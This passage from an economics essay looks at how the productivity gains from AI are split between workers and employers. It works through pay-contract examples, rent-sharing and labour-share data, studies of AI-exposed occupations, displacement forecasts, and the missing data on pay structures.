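Other forecasts come from surveys. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute says 69 leading economists took part between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in standard forecasts. A survey like this has no wage equation, so each respondent relies on their own view of how output turns into pay. Two respondents can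 predict the same growth and still disagree about who receives the income from it.

### When leaving out the contract does no harm

Whether a piece rate lasted one year or two hardly affects a forecast of average pay in 2040. The simplification is also safe where workers can change jobs and new firms can enter the market easily. Uber drivers, for example, lost most of the gain from higher fares within eight weeks.

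It is less safe to ignore the pay contract when it affects whether anyone uses the tool. In Sialkot, most soccer-ball firms did not adopt a die that would have saved them money, because cutters were paid by the piece and would have earned less while working more slowly with it. A forecaster who multiplied the saving per ball by the number of balls would have predicted a gain that mostly did not happen, and forecasting over a longer period would not necessarily have corrected the error.

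An employer's power over wages does not go away with time, so a forecast for nurses in a town with a single hospital needs a different wage rule from the start.

### The same gain with slow and fast raises

Suppose AI raises the value of an hour's work from $50 to $60 for each of 100 workers, a total gain of $1,000 an hour. Ninety of them earn hourly wages or salaries and get no raise in the first year. The other ten earn piece rates and get $6 more an hour each. Together, the workers receive $60 an hour, or 6% of the gain.

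A forecaster who predicted output correctly but assumed that the labour share would stay at 60% would have put workers' first-year gain at $600. That figure would be wrong by a factor of ten.

Now suppose that hourly wages and salaries gradually catch up, and that employers leave the piece rates alone. Each year, employers close a fraction *r* of the remaining distance to a pass-through of 60%. In year *t*, workers receive

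0.6 × [1 − 0.9 × (1 − *r*)^(*t* − 1)]

of the gain. The table shows the result for three speeds. Its last two columns assume that AI brings another gain of the same size every year, and give workers' share of all the gains so far.

| Distance closed each year | One gain, year 5 | One gain, year 10 | Yearly gains, year 5 | Yearly gains, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 39% | 16% | 25% |
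| 25% | 43% | 56% | 27% | 40% |
| 50% | 57% | 60% | 39% | 49% |

With a single gain and a reset speed of 25%, workers have 56% of the gain after ten years, close to the 60% predicted by a forecast that ignores contracts. If a new gain arrives every year, they have only 40%, because pay is still catching up with recent improvements. AI tools have improved every year since ChatGPT's release, so the last two columns are probably the better guide.

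Resets can also hurt workers. If employers cut the piece rate to $2.50 in the second year and never raised hourly pay, workers' share would fall from 6% to zero. The level pay eventually reaches matters as much as how fast it gets there. If hourly wages and salaries were moving towards a pass-through of 30%, workers as a group could never get more than 33% of the gain, however quickly employers adjusted pay.

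### How much firms share with their staff

Research on rent sharing helps to show how much pass-through to expect, at least when one firm becomes more productive than its rivals. In most of the studies that Card, Cardoso, Heining and Kline reviewed in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (2018), a firm with 10% more value added per worker (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) paid 0.5–1.5% more. If pay starts at 60% of value added, workers receive only 3–9% of the extra value as pass-through.

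Kline, Petkova, Williams and Zidar found a much larger share in *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019). They used US tax records to compare firms whose patent applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. A valuable patent raised both productivity and pay, and workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar. The two results may differ because a patent can raise a firm's income for years, while the changes recorded in ordinary company accounts are often temporary. Employers have little reason to raise wages after one good year.

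People who had worked at the firm since the year of the patent application got about twice the average share of the patent money. The raises went mainly to men and to employees in the top half of the firm's pay range, who also became less likely to leave. New recruits started on the same pay as before. Firms seem to have paid most to the people they most needed to keep.

Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2022) later estimated from American tax records that the average worker would give up about 13% of their pay to stay with their current employer, and that firms and workers split total rents roughly equally. But this split covers all the rents in existing jobs, and an employer may share a new gain less generously.

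Unlike a patent, an AI assistant that any firm can buy gives no firm a lasting advantage. I therefore expect pass-through to be closer to Card and colleagues' range than to 30 cents, unless a firm has built something its rivals cannot copy. Pass-through is similar in Makridis and Johnston's American data, where roughly 9 cents of each extra dollar goes to higher pay per worker.

Another difference from the patent results is that, in the AI data, people who changed occupation seem to have done better than those who stayed. Workers who are good with a chatbot can use that skill in other jobs, while the gains from a patent go to those who know the firm's own product.

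### Labour's record-low share

The labour share should fall if employers keep most of the gain from AI, and it has fallen in the United States. It reached 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series covers nonfarm businesses and starts in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*).

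A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all US income, was lower still at 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Profits have grown faster than pay, but neither measure means that pay has fallen in dollars.

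Labour's share of US national income began falling long before generative AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, dates the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the decline. For the rest, Barr mentions technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power.

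Delayed raises cannot explain a fall in the labour share that has lasted 25 years. Output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If none of that growth had reached workers, a labour share of 52.8% would have dropped by about one point. The share has fallen by at least seven points since 2001, and nearly every employer has reset pay many times in that period.

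Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent fall in workers' share of US income mostly predates AI. He attributes the productivity growth behind it to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and restrained hiring (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). In the second quarter, output rose by 1.7% with only 0.3% more hours of work. Pay rose by 2.6%, which left it flat or slightly lower after inflation.

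But Barr also says the decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year, when companies were adopting AI quickly. AI may well have contributed to the past year's steep decline. National figures cannot show whether it did, because they combine firms that use AI heavily with firms that barely use it.

### Higher pay in exposed occupations, or fewer juniors

Studies that compare occupations to help isolate AI's effect disagree. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, report the largest raises. They ranked American occupations by the share of their tasks that people bring to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They compared the more exposed half with a weighted mix of less exposed occupations whose earnings had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. By August 2025, weekly earnings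 in the exposed occupations were $89 higher than this comparison predicted, or about $130 in 2025 prices, and unemployment had not changed.

AI may not have caused a raise this large. In April 2024, the survey behind the data changed how it reports the highest salaries. It had counted everyone above $2,884 a week as earning $2,884, and it now assigns top earners the average for the highest-paid 3%. Exposed occupations pay more, so the change would raise their measured earnings most, and the sharp increase that Chen and colleagues found came mainly in 2024 and 2025.

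Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a team has nine experienced programmers who earn $2,000 a week and one beginner who earns $1,000, for an average of $1,900. If the firm stops hiring beginners, the average rises about 5%, to $2,000.

Something like this may be happening. Chen and colleagues cite a payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while older workers in the same occupations gained jobs. Pay changed little. The job losses occurred where AI automates tasks but not where it assists people. They also cite Dominski and Lee, who linked exposure to higher unemployment and shorter hours.

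Makridis and Johnston similarly distinguish automation from assistance. Where AI needs a person to work with it, employment rose by about 4% and wages also rose. Where it can work alone, employment did not measurably change and the total wage bill fell slightly. They found that hourly wages rose more for graduates (1.4%) than for others (0.46%), and more for workers aged 22 to 30 (1.4%) than for older ones (0.95%). So young workers in exposed industries may be earning more while fewer of them find jobs in the most exposed occupations.

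The Danish records showed no effect on pay, and because they followed individual people, a change in who gets hired could not distort them in this way. But they would not show any effect that AI had on the pay of users and non-users alike. None of these studies separates people by pay structure, so they cannot show whether workers paid by the piece did better than those paid by the hour.

### Leaders and laggards

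London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* describes a model in which an industry's least productive firms set its wage floor, because workers at other firms could take jobs there instead. If these firms automate and become more productive, they can pay more and the leading firms have to match them, but if only the leading firms automate, they have no need to raise pay.

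Suppose a leading firm earns $60 from an hour of work and pays $30, because that is what the weakest firm in the industry pays. Labour gets half of the leader's income. If the weakest firm improves and raises pay to $33, the leader has to pay $33 too, and labour's share rises to 55%. If instead the leader improves and earns $70 an hour while the weakest firm does not change, pay stays at $30 and labour's share falls to 43%.

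This result comes from a model that assumes staff at leading firms would take a job at the weakest one, though a top law firm's associates, for example, have better options. Still, it suggests that a cheap assistant that every firm can buy would be better for wages than an expensive system that only the largest firms can build, even if both added the same amount to national output.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used American CVs and job advertisements to see which firms had adopted AI between 2010 and 2023, mostly before generative AI. Within a firm, jobs whose tasks AI could do fell as a share of employment. An occupation with exposure one standard deviation higher lost about 14% of its share. When AI could do only some of a job's tasks very well, workers spent more time on the others, which offset part of the loss.

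Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, and this growth supported even the jobs exposed to AI. Some occupations with little exposure to AI shrank as a share of total employment. The share of food preparation workers, for example, fell slightly because their employers seldom used AI and grew more slowly. Forecasts based only on which tasks AI can do would miss these losses.

### People who are not hired

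A contract can divide a gain only between an employer and its current employees. If AI lets a firm replace eight of its ten translators, a generous piece rate helps the two who remain, but the other eight get none of the gain from their old employer, whatever their old pay terms were.

The contract can still affect who is replaced first. In the original example, each unit made with the AI tool costs the employer $3 in pay under the piece rate and $2.50 under the hourly wage. If a newer system could make a unit without a worker for $2.75, the employer would save money by replacing the piece worker but not the hourly one. The piece worker would have to accept a rate cut to keep the job, so a high pass-through is worth less to a worker the employer can replace.

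Employers might even replace more workers than is good for employers as a group. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each expect better AI to win them customers from their rivals. They all automate for this reason, so none gains customers, but the jobs are still lost. Better AI makes this problem worse. People are not necessarily worse off overall in the model, because automation also makes goods cheaper.

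Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect more. They forecast that the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one will fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.2% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and to 55.0% if it progresses rapidly, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Much of the decline would happen anyway as the population ages. The two forecasts differ by 4.2 points, or about 7% of the workforce. The economists are very unsure about the rapid scenario, with a range of 45.5% to 61.0%.

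People without a job can gain from AI only through lower prices, taxes and benefits, or ownership. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, which Barr cites, the wealthiest tenth of American households held nearly three quarters of all wealth and the bottom half held about 2%. If households owned AI companies in the same proportions, the bottom half would receive about 2 cents of each extra dollar of profit. The economists expect the top tenth's share of wealth to rise from 71.2% to 75% by 2050, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

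Those profits may turn out smaller than investors hope. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) describes one future in which competition makes AI cheap and available to everyone, and another in which a few companies dominate and most of the return goes to their owners. In the first, customers get much of the gain, including those who have lost their jobs. A forecast of incomes after AI has replaced many workers therefore depends far more on how much AI companies compete and who owns them than on whether the remaining workers earn by the hour or by the piece.

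### The missing data on pay structures

As long as most people still have jobs, forecasters could predict incomes much better with more detail about how people are paid, which few statistical agencies collect. The American survey that Chen and colleagues used already asks employees whether they are paid by the hour. It could also ask whether their pay depends on output, what happens if they finish early, and when their employer last changed the rate or target. It could ask self-employed people whether they bill by the hour, the unit or the project.

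Researchers could use payroll companies' records, which often list base pay, commissions and bonuses separately, to see how long a bonus stays high after a firm introduces an AI tool. To detect a cut in the rate paid per unit, they would also need output data, because a worker whose pay is steady at $30 an hour may be making 10 units an hour or 12. Call centres, hospitals and delivery apps already count units of work, but they rarely publish the counts alongside pay.

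Adding a question about pay structure to a linked survey like Denmark's would let forecasters replace the example's 90 hourly and salaried workers and 10 piece workers with real numbers for each occupation. They could also estimate how quickly each group's pay catches up.
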